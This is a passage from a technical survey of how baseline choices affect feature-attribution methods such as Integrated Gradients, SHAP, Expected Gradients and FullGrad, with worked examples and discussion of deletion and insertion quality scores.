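No direct replication seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, but the test is still used. Quantus, an open-source toolkit for evaluating explanations, includes a version that shifts the inputs by −1 by default, adjusts the model's bias, and reports whether the attributions stayed the same. Its documentation does not mention moving the baseline, so a user who tests IG with a fixed zero baseline should expect IG to fail. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, cites the original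 result as evidence that some attribution methods are sensitive to input changes "that have no effect on the model". That wording omits the baseline and the bias adjustment. Without the adjustment, the shift would change the output, because the original linear model outputs 9 at (4, 2), not 8.

Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, tests a related change inside the network. In a transformer, multiplying one set of attention weights by a constant and dividing its partner set by the same constant leaves every output the same but changes the gradients with respect to those weights. A gradient-based pruning rule removed different parts from two such versions of one language classifier, and the pruned models scored 51% and 95%. Kim points out that attributions to input features don't have this problem, because they depend only on the function the network computes. Shifting the data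 does change that function, so IG stays the same only if the baseline shifts too.

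## How much baselines affect explanations of trained models

Simple functions worked out by hand show how a new baseline can change an explanation, but not how much it does so in a trained network. Researchers have studied the size of this effect by changing the baseline while keeping the model and its inputs fixed. Some compare the attributions directly, while others score each set of attributions by how well it identifies the features the model relies on. None of the studies below was designed to compare attribution totals, although doing so takes only one run of the model per baseline.

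### Early comparisons on images and tables

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* applied IG to Inception V4 with several baselines, including a blurred copy of the photograph, uniform random noise and a sample of training images. To rate the explanations, it replaced the pixels with the highest attributions in 1,000 correctly classified photographs and recorded how far the score for the correct class fell. Explanations were rated higher when the score fell faster.

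The noise and training-image baselines beat most others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that the test favoured baselines resembling its removal method. In a second test, which removed a box around the centre of mass of the attributions, all the baselines scored about the same and only slightly better than chance, perhaps because the main object is usually in the middle of a photograph.

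Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, ran a similar test on five tabular datasets, including spam emails and credit card fraud. They combined four attribution methods with six baselines and replaced the highest-ranked features with random noise. They again used a quality score, the drop in the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

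No baseline was best in every case, and on the fraud data all six did equally well. Uniform noise had done well on photographs, but here it often did little or no better than a random control. Haug and colleagues suggest that this is because it produces records unlike any in the data. A sample of training records, a constant and a blurred record usually did well, though the blurred record did so only because it was nearly a constant itself. Blurring averages neighbouring columns, and the order of columns in a table is arbitrary, so Haug and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 random orders.

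### Physical simulators, brain recordings and a chaotic system

More recent studies look at the attributions themselves. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) explains neural operators, which are networks used in place of solvers for physical equations. For example, a neural operator might predict the pressure throughout a rock from a map of how easily fluid passes through each part of it. OperatorSHAP trains a second network to estimate Shapley values for regions of the input.

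For flow through rock and a chemical diffusion problem, Stiller and colleagues compared a baseline of zero with the mean of each input field. The two attribution maps differed greatly on one rock sample, because zero permeability turns a region into a barrier, while the mean turns it into ordinary rock. They warn that maps from different baselines "need not be correlated". They show this difference in how attribution is divided across the input with pictures, but do not quantify it. The choice of baseline hardly matters in other problems, such as their heat-flow problem, where the inputs have a mean close to zero and the two baselines nearly coincide.

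Šarčević and Frid (2026) found much less change in a study of brain recordings, *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*. They trained a network to detect depression from the electrical activity at 19 points on the scalp, using data from 70 patients and 70 healthy people. The network classified about 91% of them correctly. They ranked the 19 channels by their IG attributions under two baselines and compared the rankings, so they measured allocation. Agreement was high in all five rounds of cross-validation, although the paper plots the values without stating them.

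This stability is only limited evidence that the choice of baseline has little effect. The paper compares a zero signal with a second baseline, which it describes as random noise in the methods section but as specific to each person in the results section. If it was noise, the two baselines had the same average, because the researchers had rescaled every channel to have mean zero. They also averaged the absolute values of the attributions over time and people before ranking the channels, so attributions could change sign or move from one moment to another without affecting the ranking.

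The same study found that DeepSHAP's channel rankings agreed much less with those from the other methods. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was between 0.36 and 0.44, compared with 0.93 between IG and another gradient-based method. Šarčević and Frid explain this by the methods' different assumptions. Part of the gap may come from the baseline, since DeepSHAP measured attributions relative to 40 random training segments.

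The Lorenz-63 system consists of three equations whose solutions trace a chaotic path around the two lobes of a butterfly shape. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a network that forecasts the system a short time ahead almost perfectly. With the average state as the IG baseline, the pattern of importance was roughly the same on both lobes. When they moved the baseline to the far edge of the left lobe, importance was close to zero near that edge and grew towards the right lobe.

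These maps sum absolute attributions over the three forecast variables, so they mix changes in the total with changes in allocation. Near the left-lobe baseline, the forecast is almost the same as at the baseline, so completeness forces the total towards zero. Higgs and colleagues don't separate the two effects or measure either. They also tried SHAP with a different set of baselines for each state, drawn from nearby real states. The result looked much like a map of plain gradients, because both describe the effect of small changes.

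They also recount a 2023 climate study by Mamalakis and colleagues in which a network predicted the global mean temperature from a map of temperatures. With a baseline of zero, the attributions explained why the prediction for 2022 was 15.4 °C rather than 0 °C, and they were spread broadly over the tropics and subtropics. With the year 2025 as the baseline, they explained why 2022 was 0.3 °C cooler, and all of them were small. The two baselines imply totals of about 15.4 °C and −0.3 °C for the same prediction.

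### Different maps, equal faithfulness

Stiller and colleagues also report that the choice of baseline did not meaningfully change their faithfulness score. This result is compatible with their warning about the maps because the score measures something else.

Let d(S) be the change in output, relative to the baseline, when the regions in a set S take their input values and all the others keep their baseline values. The score measures how well the attributions of the regions in S add up to d(S), over 10,000 random sets:

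$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S \big(d(S) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i\big)^2}{\sum_S \big(d(S) - \bar{d}\,\big)^2}$$

Here d̄ is the average of d(S) over the sampled sets. A perfect score is 1. Changing the baseline changes both the attributions and d(S), so the score compares each explanation with a different set of correct answers.

Two perfect explanations of the linear model 2x₁ − x₂ + 3 can differ widely. At the input (3, 1), the baseline (0, 0) gives the attributions (6, −1), and the baseline (3, 6) gives (0, 5). The two rank the features in opposite orders, but both predict every d(S) exactly and score 1, as do the attributions from the absurd baseline (100, 0).

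The score falls below 1 if the features interact or if the attributions are poor estimates. For flow through rock, with a baseline of zero, the median score was 0.904 with 64 input regions and 0.950 with 1,024. Scores with the mean baseline were similar, which indicates that OperatorSHAP's attributions summarize the model about equally well with either baseline, though this doesn't make the two maps interchangeable.

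### Deletion and insertion scores

Researchers rely on quality scores partly because an attribution map that looks right can be wrong. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a network trained on images of handwritten digits whose top left corners had been altered to reveal the answer. The network relied heavily on the corner, and attributions measured from the training data correctly showed this. To a human, however, an edge detector looks like the better explanation because it outlines the digit.

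The deletion score tests attributions by removing features in order of importance:

1. Rank the features from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Replace the first feature with some substitute value and run the model.
3. Replace the second feature as well, run the model again, and continue until every feature has its substitute value.
4. Add up the outputs from all these runs.

A low score is good, because removing the most important features first should make the output fall early. The insertion score, for which a high value is good, starts with every feature at its substitute value, restores the features from highest to lowest attribution, and adds up the outputs.

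For example, the model 2x₁ + x₂ outputs 6 at the input (1, 4). If the substitute value is zero, removing x₂ first gives outputs of 2 and then 0, for a deletion score of 2 + 0 = 2. Removing x₁ first gives 4 and then 0, for a score of 4 + 0 = 4. Lower deletion scores are better, so an explanation should rank x₂ first. The same ranking is better under insertion, where higher scores are better, because restoring x₂ first scores 4 + 6 = 10 and restoring x₁ first scores 2 + 6 = 8.

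The test needs substitute values because an ordinary network can't run with a pixel missing. These values form a second baseline, called the replacement baseline, which can differ from the one used to compute the attributions. For example, a researcher could compute attributions with a black image as the baseline and then test them by blurring pixels.

### Changing only the replacement

*Back to the Baseline* tested how much the replacement baseline matters by computing deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, using the image classifier ResNet50. The replacements included random noise, a single value such as zero or the mean, local averages, shuffled pixels, and versions of the image that kept only part of its frequency spectrum.

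The ranking of the attribution methods changed substantially with the replacement, so anyone could pick a replacement that favoured a particular method. The deletion ranking was just as unreliable for a vision transformer, a different type of image classifier.

Insertion seemed much better. Over 14,000 explanations and 11 replacements, it ranked the methods fairly consistently for ResNet50 and slightly less consistently for the transformer. But on average, 80% of the insertion score came from off-distribution images, which the paper identified by comparing the network's internal response to each image with its response to the most similar training image.

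Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, so it favours methods that produce an image resembling the network's training data in the fewest steps. The ranking of methods may be stable across replacements because they all share this flaw. Deletion starts from the real photograph, and most of its score comes from early steps, when the image is still mostly intact.

A good replacement should remove the information in a region and still leave an image the network can handle normally. The paper measured removal by how far the network's raw scores fell, and found that standard replacements that removed more information also produced stranger images. With most replacements, the network confidently predicted some class even when the image consisted only of replacement values.

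Filling the gap with realistic content from an image generator doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a classifier recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. Deletion removes the snow first, and the generator fills the gap with more snow based on the rest of the scene. If deletion then removes the dog, the generator may put snow there too, which adds to the evidence for "husky".

Another option is to remove the pixels from the training images as well and retrain the model. The altered images then resemble the training data, but the test is run on a different model. If the original model relied on one of two nearly identical features, the retrained model can use the other and perform just as well, which would make a correct attribution look wrong.

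Blücher and colleagues proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to make rankings more consistent. *Back to the Baseline* later found that the combined score still depended on the replacement, and suggested that the earlier tests looked stable because they left out replacements that remove a lot of information.

### Why the best method changes even for a linear model

For a linear model we can work out which order gives the best deletion score. Let wᵢ be the weight of feature i and rᵢ its replacement value, so that replacing the feature lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ). The feature replaced first lowers the output in all n runs, the next one in n − 1 runs, and so on. If u₁, …, uₙ is the order of replacement, then

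$$\text{deletion score} = n f(x) - \sum_{j=1}^{n} (n-j+1)\, w_{u_j}\big(x_{u_j} - r_{u_j}\big)$$

The score is lowest when the features with the largest wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ) go first. With zero as the replacement, this quantity is wᵢxᵢ, which is both the gradient times the input and the IG attribution from a zero baseline. These two methods are therefore optimal, as *Back to the Baseline* proves. (Its proof gives IG as half of wᵢxᵢ. That is a slip, and it would break completeness, but it doesn't affect the ranking.)

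The paper's second replacement adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature. On average, this changes the output by wᵢ/2 regardless of the feature's value, so the best order depends only on the weights. The paper concludes that plain gradients, which are the weights in a linear model, become optimal.

The weights determine the order, but the paper has the direction wrong. Noise between 0 and 1 raises a feature by 0.5 on average, so the output rises most when noise replaces a feature that has a large positive weight. Replacing features in order from smallest weight to largest therefore gives the lowest score, and this is the reverse of the order given by plain gradients. Noise between −1 and 0 would favour plain gradients.

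The model 2x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 4) shows this. IG from a zero baseline gives (2, 4) and ranks x₂ first, while the plain gradient is (2, 1) and ranks x₁ first. Their deletion scores, averaged over the noise where there is any, are:

| Replacement | IG from zero (x₂ first) | Plain gradient (x₁ first) | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 | 4 | IG from zero |
| The values (0, 3) | 8 | 7 | Plain gradient |
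| Add noise between 0 and 1 | 14 | 14.5 | IG from zero |
| Add noise between −1 and 0 | 10 | 9.5 | Plain gradient |
| Add noise between −0.5 and 0.5 | 12 | 12 | Neither |

The paper's main point still holds after the correction. Every row uses the same model, input and two explanations, but which explanation does better depends on the replacement.

### A replacement designed for the model

*Back to the Baseline* argues that the replacement should depend on the model, because a network may still respond to a black or grey patch that looks empty to people. It proposes searching for an image that brings every activation in the layer before the output as close to zero as possible. If they all reach zero, only the constant terms of the last layer contribute to the scores. To keep the image from looking too artificial, the search fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at its dataset average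 and adjusts only the phases.

The resulting images removed information more effectively than the standard replacements and stayed closer to the training data. They also differed greatly between networks, which supports the argument that no single image is empty for every model.

The method's search may not find the best image, as the paper acknowledges. An image with zero activations may also be unlike the training images, because even the closest of them may produce activations far from zero. Even with zero activations, the constant terms in the last layer can favour some classes. The search makes a whole image uninformative, but deletion pastes parts of it into a photograph, and the edges between the two could activate the network again.

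The evidence that this replacement is better also comes from the two properties the paper set out to improve. It doesn't show that the replacement ranks attribution methods correctly, since nobody knows the correct ranking.

### Can a quality score choose the attribution baseline?

In the linear model, the best order for a deletion test with replacement values r is the order of the IG attributions from the baseline r. Replacing the features with zeros therefore favours IG from zero, while replacing them with (0, 3) favours IG from (0, 3), whose attributions of (2, 1) rank x₁ first. This makes a test that paints pixels black a poor way to choose between a black baseline and a blurred one. Real networks don't follow the formula exactly, but the success of the blurred baseline in the blurring test of 2020 suggests the same bias.

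Knowing the true equations of a system doesn't remove this circularity. Higgs and colleagues used the Lorenz equations to build reference explanations that don't depend on their network, and each family of attribution methods agreed best with the reference built with its own formula. For every method except one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, attribution sizes correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference and at only 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. Even the reference for IG starts from a chosen baseline.

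Quality scores are most useful when the replacement represents something that could happen. If a broken sensor reads zero, a deletion test with zeros shows which attributions best identify the sensors whose failure would change the prediction. Scores can also reveal attributions that do no better than a random ranking under many replacements. They can't determine whether a doctor should compare a patient with an average patient or a healthy one, because that depends on what the doctor wants to know.

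## Reference distributions and neutral baselines

To explain why a model gives a patient a high risk score, we could compare the patient with everyone in a hospital's records, one person at a time, and average the attributions. The records then serve as a reference distribution, a collection of baselines in place of a single one. Let Q be the distribution and X' a baseline drawn from it. Averaging both sides of the completeness rule gives

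$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{X'\sim Q}\big[\phi_i(x, X')\big] = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X'\sim Q}\big[f(X')\big]$$

where the symbol E stands for an average over Q. The mean output over the reference distribution has replaced f(x'). If we switch to another distribution, the total changes by the difference between the two mean outputs.

### Expected Gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced Expected Gradients, which averages IG over the training data. Computing IG in full for every baseline would be slow, so the method samples:

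1. Draw a baseline x' at random from the training data.
2. Draw a random position α between 0 and 1 on the line from x' to the input.
3. Multiply each feature's gradient at that position by xᵢ − x'ᵢ.
4. Repeat, and average the results.

Each draw takes only one gradient calculation. Erion and colleagues needed this speed because they used attributions during training, for instance to penalize an image classifier when neighbouring pixels received very different attributions. One draw per image at each training step was enough, since the errors averaged out over many steps. They used 100 draws to produce attribution maps of the finished classifiers.

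A single draw can be far from the correct attribution. For the one-feature model x², with baseline 0 and input 1, the correct attribution is 1, but the gradient at position α is 2α, so one draw can give anything from 0 to 2. The computed total has random error from both the choice of positions and the choice of baselines. With a fixed number of gradient calculations, it is best to draw a new baseline for every position, because extra positions on the same line reduce only the error from the choice of positions. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports that one position per baseline works well for Expected Gradients.

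In Erion and colleagues' tests on synthetic data, Expected Gradients beat IG on 17 of 18 measures, typically by about 2%. All the tests hid features by replacing them with values based on the data, which may have favoured Expected Gradients because it also takes its baselines from the data.

### SHAP and the size of the background dataset

SHAP software takes a background dataset, a set of example rows that serve as baselines. To find the value of a feature set S, the usual procedure keeps the features in S at their input values, fills in the others from each background row in turn, and averages the model's outputs. When S is empty, every feature comes from the background, so the base value is the model's mean output over the background rows.

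Computation time grows with the number of rows, so many users take a random sample. Let x'₁, …, x'ₘ be m independent draws from the reference distribution. The total is then

$$\hat{T} = f(x) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f(x'_j)$$

The first term is fixed, so all the sampling error comes from the mean. If the model's outputs have standard deviation σ over the reference distribution, the mean of m independent outputs has variance σ²/m, and

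$$\text{standard error of } \hat{T} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}$$

With a standard deviation of 2 and 100 rows, the standard error is 2/√100 = 0.2. About 95% of such samples would give a total within 0.4 of the correct total. Halving the standard error would take 400 rows.

The software's additivity check cannot detect this error, because the attributions sum exactly to the difference between the prediction and the sample's mean prediction. Explaining more predictions doesn't help either. If a hospital uses the same 100 reference rows for all its patients, every patient's total is wrong by the same amount.

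Hentschel illustrates this with the earlier model (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, whose outputs have a standard deviation of about 2.65. For 100 rows, the formula gives a standard error of 0.26. The mean output over one random sample of 100 was 2.17 instead of 2, a difference of less than one standard error.

The allocation also varies between samples. Hentschel explained a handwritten-digit classifier 1,000 times, each time with a new background of 100 random training images. The attributions differed between runs by about 10% of their typical size, and on average two runs shared about 92% of their ten most important pixels. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) shows how to calculate confidence intervals for attributions from sampled references, which lets a reader see how much of a difference could be due to chance.

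### The choice that averaging leaves open

A larger reference sample makes the attributions depend less on which rows were drawn, but they still depend on the distribution the rows came from. Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% risk, and its average prediction is 5% at one hospital and 20% at another. The patient's attributions sum to 25 percentage points relative to the first hospital's patients and 10 relative to the second's. Sampling more records from each hospital would make both sums more precise but would not remove the difference between them.

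Expected Gradients avoids choosing a single baseline, but using the training data as the reference distribution is also a choice. Erion and colleagues write that the method "avoids an arbitrary choice of baseline". *FRInGe* (2026) makes the more careful claim that averaging reduces dependence on any specific baseline. It also cites particle physics work in which averaging over background events gave more meaningful attributions than a baseline of zero. That distribution suits a physicist who wants to know what distinguishes a collision from the background.

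Kavak and Wachinger use random noise as their reference distribution, so they need no training images. They draw each pixel from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 and clip it to the valid range from −1 (black) to 1. This greatly reduces the black-pixel problem but doesn't eliminate it. About 16% of the draws fall below −1 and become black, so a black pixel still gets zero attribution from roughly one baseline in six.

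A selectively chosen background can mislead a reader who sees only the attributions.

### Average output and average input

It is tempting to save time by averaging the background rows first and using the average input as a single baseline. For a linear model, this gives the same attributions as averaging over the rows. For the product x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), IG shows the difference:

| Baselines | Mean output | Attributions | Total |
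|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 0.5 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| Their average input, (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | (0.375, 0.375) | 0.75 |

Both pairs of baselines have the same average input, but their mean outputs differ, and neither equals the output at the average input. The mean of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance, which measures how the features vary together and cannot be determined from the average input. The covariance is 0.25 in the first pair, where the features rise and fall together, and −0.25 in the second, where one is high when the other is low.

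A single feature can cause the same problem if the model's response to it is nonlinear. The mean of x² equals the square of x's mean plus x's variance. In Hentschel's model, x₁ has variance 1, so the mean output exceeds the output at the average input by 1.

Xie and Al-Moubayed used the average input anyway, taking the mean of 100 training examples as their baseline. The inputs to their sentiment classifiers came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity down into thousands of features. They chose the mean because about 87% of the feature values were zero, and a baseline of zero would have given all those inactive features an attribution of zero. With the mean as the baseline, a feature with a mean of 0.1 and a weight of 2 in a linear classifier gets an attribution of −0.2 when it is inactive.

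Zero means "absent" for these features, so a zero baseline would have been reasonable for identifying which active features produced the prediction. A mean baseline also lets absent features receive attribution, such as a feature for praise in a review that contains none. But it makes many features slightly active at once, which probably never happens with a real text.

Absences were hard to detect with the mean baseline. Xie and Al-Moubayed deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence and checked whether the attributions identified the features whose activity had changed. SHAP values, measured from the same 100 training examples, scored 0.520, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.792 when they added a sentiment clause to a neutral sentence. They suspect that deletions scored lower because they spread small changes over many features.

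### Replacing features independently or conditionally

Even after choosing a reference distribution, we have to decide how to fill in missing features. Sarpong and Commey give formulas for the two main options. Independent replacement draws the missing features without regard to the present ones:

$$v_{\text{ind}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,\, X'_{N\setminus S})\big]$$

Conditional replacement draws them only from cases that match the input on the features in S:

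$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional replacement, but SHAP software often uses independent replacement as an approximation. If both methods draw from the same data, their attributions have the same sum, because both start from the mean output when no features are present and end at f(x) when all are. The methods can divide that sum differently among the features when the features are correlated.

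Take a model that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. Suppose both features have mean 0, and that among cases with a given x₂, the average of x₁ is 0.8 times x₂. At the input (2, 2), the values of the sets are:

| Replacement | No features | x₁ only | x₂ only | Both | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | (2, 0) |
| Conditional | 0 | 2 | 1.6 | 2 | (1.2, 0.8) |

With conditional replacement, knowing x₂ alone raises the expected output to 1.6 because x₂ is informative about x₁. x₂'s Shapley value includes credit for that information.

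This example is also the best argument for independent replacement. The model never uses x₂, yet conditional replacement gives x₂ 40% of the credit. Someone who relied on that attribution would try to change the prediction by changing x₂ and fail, and an engineer looking for a fault would look in the wrong place. Hentschel recounts that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum defended independent replacement by arguing that an explanation should be true to the model.

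The case for conditional replacement is strongest when independent replacement creates impossible inputs, such as a child's height with an adult's weight. If x₁ and x₂ are equal in every real case, the models x₁, x₂ and 2x₁ − x₂ make identical predictions on all real data. At (2, 2), independent replacement gives the attributions (2, 0), (0, 2) and (4, −2), while conditional replacement gives (1, 1) for all three. The attributions under independent replacement differ only because the models differ on inputs that never occur, and nothing in the training data favors one of these models over another. Hentschel names Aas, Jullum and Løland among those who hold, for this kind of reason, that explanations should respect the dependence between features.

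Independent replacement seems the better choice for finding faults and for advising people on what to change. The three models do differ, since a failure of the sensor that measures x₁ would change the first model's prediction but not the second's. Conditional replacement suits a researcher who wants to know what information in the data a prediction reflects. It is harder to carry out because it needs an estimate of the conditional average for each subset of features, and 20 features have more than a million subsets.

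### Canonical Integrated Gradients

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) interprets SHAP values as explaining why a model outputs f(x) rather than its average output, E(f(x)), and points out that there may be no input with that average output. If a model gives half of all loan applicants a score of 0 and the other half 1, the average is 0.5, which no applicant receives. Merrick and Taly ask instead why the model outputs f(x) rather than f(r), where r is an actual reference input.

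Canonical Integrated Gradients, which Hentschel proposed in 2026, uses actual inputs whose output is close to a chosen neutral value. The method has three parts:

- **The neutral prediction, f₀.** This is the best constant prediction for someone who knows nothing about the case. Hentschel uses the mean outcome for regression and the overall class probabilities for classification.
- **The neutral set.** This contains every input for which the model outputs f₀. In a nonlinear model, it is usually a curve or surface rather than a single point.
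- **The reference distribution.** This is the data distribution restricted to the neutral set, so common kinds of neutral input count more than rare ones.

Few observations have an output of exactly f₀, so the method weights all of them by how close they come. If observation i has the gap rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − f₀, its initial weight is proportional to

$$\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2}(r_i/\tau)^2\big)$$

where τ sets how quickly the weights fall as the gap grows. Hentschel suggests choosing τ so that about 5% of the observations have gaps smaller than τ. The weighted mean output may still miss f₀ slightly, so a second step adjusts the weights as little as possible to make it exact.

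For example, if three observations have gaps of −1, 0 and 2, and τ is 1, the initial weights are 0.35, 0.57 and 0.08, and the weighted mean gap is −0.19. The second step changes the weights to 0.26, 0.61 and 0.13, which brings the mean gap to zero. If every observed prediction were above f₀, no set of weights could bring it to zero. Hentschel would take that as a sign that the model is poorly calibrated or that the data have changed.

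Restricting the baselines in this way reduces the sampling error of the total. If the model outputs exactly f₀ on every baseline, σ is 0, so even a small sample gives the right total and the choice of sample affects only how that total is allocated among the features.

#### The synthetic model

In the model (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, f₀ is 2. Averaged over a million inputs, Expected Gradients gives both features an attribution of zero, because it compares the population with itself. Canonical Integrated Gradients gives x₁ an average of 0.44 and x₂ an average of −0.44. The average for x₂ is negative because inputs with an output of 2 have an average x₂ of 0.44, which is higher than a typical input's. Expected Gradients also needs 3.83 times as many baselines as Canonical Integrated Gradients to estimate its attributions equally precisely.

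Hentschel regards these averages as genuine structure in the model, but selecting baselines by their output makes one feature's reference value depend on how the model uses the others. Here the two features are independent, and x₂ adds exactly its own value to the output. If we replaced (x₁ − 1)² with x₁, the effect of x₂ would be the same, but its average in the neutral set would become 0, and every attribution to x₂ would rise by 0.44. Expected Gradients doesn't have this problem in an additive model.

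#### Digits and house prices

Hentschel also trained a classifier on 8×8-pixel images of handwritten digits. Averaged over 540 test images, pixel importance under Canonical Integrated Gradients correlated at about 0.99 with importance under Expected Gradients and with importance measured from the average image, but at only 0.75 with importance measured from a black image. Individual explanations differed more. The most important pixel was the same as under Expected Gradients in about 55% of images, and the same as with the average image in 59%. Canonical Integrated Gradients was only slightly more precise here, since Expected Gradients needed about 1.08 times as many baselines to match it.

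The third test used a model of house prices in Ames, Iowa, which predicts the logarithm of the price. The neutral prediction, the mean over the training sales, was 12.014. The model's output for the average house was 11.948, which corresponds to a price about 6% lower, so IG with that baseline explained each prediction's difference from 11.948 rather than from 12.014. Expected Gradients came closer, with a mean output of 12.002 over its 1,000 baselines. The overall importance of the features was nearly identical under all the methods, with correlations of at least 0.995. But for roughly 17% to 20% of houses, the most important feature differed from the one under Canonical Integrated Gradients.

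Explaining 1,000 houses took 1.5 seconds with Canonical Integrated Gradients and 18.7 seconds with Expected Gradients. Most of the speedup came from keeping only 123 baselines, since Canonical Integrated Gradients took 17.6 seconds with all 1,465 training houses as weighted baselines. Expected Gradients would also be much faster with 123 baselines, but its total would have a larger sampling error.

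These comparisons measure only how closely the methods agree, because the digit and housing data provide no correct attributions to check them against. The choice between realistic reference distributions matters less to a reader who only wants to know which features are important overall than to a homeowner who wants an explanation of one valuation.

### Who chooses the neutral value?

Hentschel calls "Why f(x) rather than f₀?" the canonical question, because other questions add information to the comparison. In *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021), Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues argue that the user should supply the reference value as part of the question. A chemist might ask why a model predicts an energy of 2,500 kJ/mol rather than 1,000, and a seller might ask why an item is worth $1,200 rather than its usual $1,000.

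Their main example is an auction with two bids, 1,100 and 900, where the price is the higher bid. They say each bidder gets roughly half the credit when the price is measured from zero. With both baseline bids at zero, the baseline Shapley value gives the bidders 650 and 450, while IG gives the first bidder all 1,100 because that bid is the higher one at every point on the line from the baseline to the actual bids. But if the seller won't accept less than 1,000 and wants to know who was responsible for the extra 100, both baseline bids can be set to 1,000. Both methods then give 100 to the first bidder and nothing to the second, whose bid was below the minimum price.

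If auctions of this kind bring in 1,040 on average, the neutral question is about a gap of 60. Explaining that gap would help someone comparing auctions, but the seller wants to explain a profit of 100. Hentschel accepts questions like the seller's and calls them contextual, and in the companion paper on Shapley values, a decision threshold can serve as the neutral value. The two views therefore conflict less than they seem to. The remaining dispute is over whether there is one correct default for a user with no particular comparison in mind.

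The best constant prediction, f₀, depends on how we penalize errors. It is the mean if we square them and the median if we take their absolute values. For incomes or house prices, which have a long upper tail, the two can be far apart. The scale matters too, since converting the mean log price back to a price doesn't give the mean price.

Hentschel's two papers use different neutral values for classifiers. The paper on IG averages the class probabilities and converts the result to raw scores, while the paper on Shapley values averages the raw scores. If a two-class classifier gives half its cases a raw score of 4 and the other half −2, the average probability is 0.55, which corresponds to a raw score of 0.2, but the average raw score is 1. The totals under the two definitions therefore differ by 0.8 for every case.

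*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) instead ties "uninformative" to entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when all possibilities are equally likely. For a model that predicts a disease affecting 1% of patients, the neutral probability would be 50% by this standard (a raw score of 0) and 1% by Hentschel's (a raw score of −4.6). A doctor who knows how rare the disease is would find 1% more useful, but the disease's rarity is itself information about the population.

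The mean prediction is a sensible default, but calling it "canonical" overstates its status. Letzgus and colleagues are right that the user's purpose should come first, especially when the output has a unit such as money or energy.

A user's reference value still doesn't determine the allocation, because the model can give many inputs that same output. In the auction, baseline bids of 0 and 1,000 also give a price of 1,000. With that baseline, the baseline Shapley value is 150 for the first bidder and −50 for the second, instead of 100 and 0. To address this, Letzgus and colleagues suggest averaging over several inputs with the reference output, perhaps with weights. Hentschel's method supplies such weights. The seller could set f₀ to 1,000 and give the most weight to past auctions that the model prices close to 1,000. The seller would then choose the total, and real bids would determine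 how to divide it.

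## Methods proposed to reduce or remove baseline dependence

Some attribution methods have no baseline setting, some choose a baseline automatically, and some use the user's baseline but are supposed to be less sensitive to it. "Robust to the baseline" can mean that the sum of the attributions stays the same, that the individual attributions stay the same, or only that a quality score does. Most of the published evidence concerns quality scores.

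### Methods with no baseline setting

The plain gradient uses no baseline, so it can't vary with one. For the linear model f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3, it is (2, −1) at every input. These two values sum to 1, but the output at (3, 1) is 8, which is 5 more than the output at (0, 0). Gradients are rates of change, so the 2 means two units of output per unit of x₁. If x₁ is an age and x₂ a blood pressure, the sum of their gradients has no sensible unit.

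FullGrad, which Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret introduced in 2019, accounts for the whole output by giving the bias terms scores of their own. Value times gradient already sums to the output in a ReLU network without biases. FullGrad extends this to networks with biases by treating each bias bⱼ as one more input:

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}$$

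In the linear example, the features get (6, −1) and the bias gets 3. Together these sum to 8, the full prediction, but the features' total is still 5.

The bias part and the base value f(0) are both 3 here, but they can differ in a nonlinear network. For example, ReLU(x − 1) outputs 2 at x = 3. The gradient there is 1, so FullGrad attributes 3 to the feature and −1 to the bias. The output at zero is 0, so IG from a zero baseline would attribute 2 to the feature. At x = 0.5 the ReLU is off, and FullGrad attributes 0 to both the feature and the bias. The bias part therefore depends on the input, unlike a base value.

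FullGrad also has a built-in zero point. After the earlier shift of the data by (1, 1), it gives the features (8, −2) and the bias 2. The grand sum is 8 again, but the features' total has risen from 5 to 6. (The published heatmaps don't preserve even the grand sum, since FullGrad takes absolute values and rescales the scores before drawing them.)

Layer-wise relevance propagation also needs a rule for biases. Suppose a neuron has inputs aᵢ, weights wᵢ and bias b, and R is its "relevance", the part of the output that later layers pass back to it. The basic rule gives input i

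$$R_i = \frac{w_i a_i}{\sum_j w_j a_j + b}\, R$$

and the bias keeps the share b / (Σⱼwⱼaⱼ + b). Other versions pass the bias's share on to the inputs. If we treat the linear example as one neuron with a relevance of 8, the choice makes a large difference:

| Treatment of the bias | x₁ | x₂ | Bias | Features' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bias keeps its share | 6 | −1 | 3 | 5 |
| Leave the bias out of the denominator | 9.6 | −1.6 | None | 8 |
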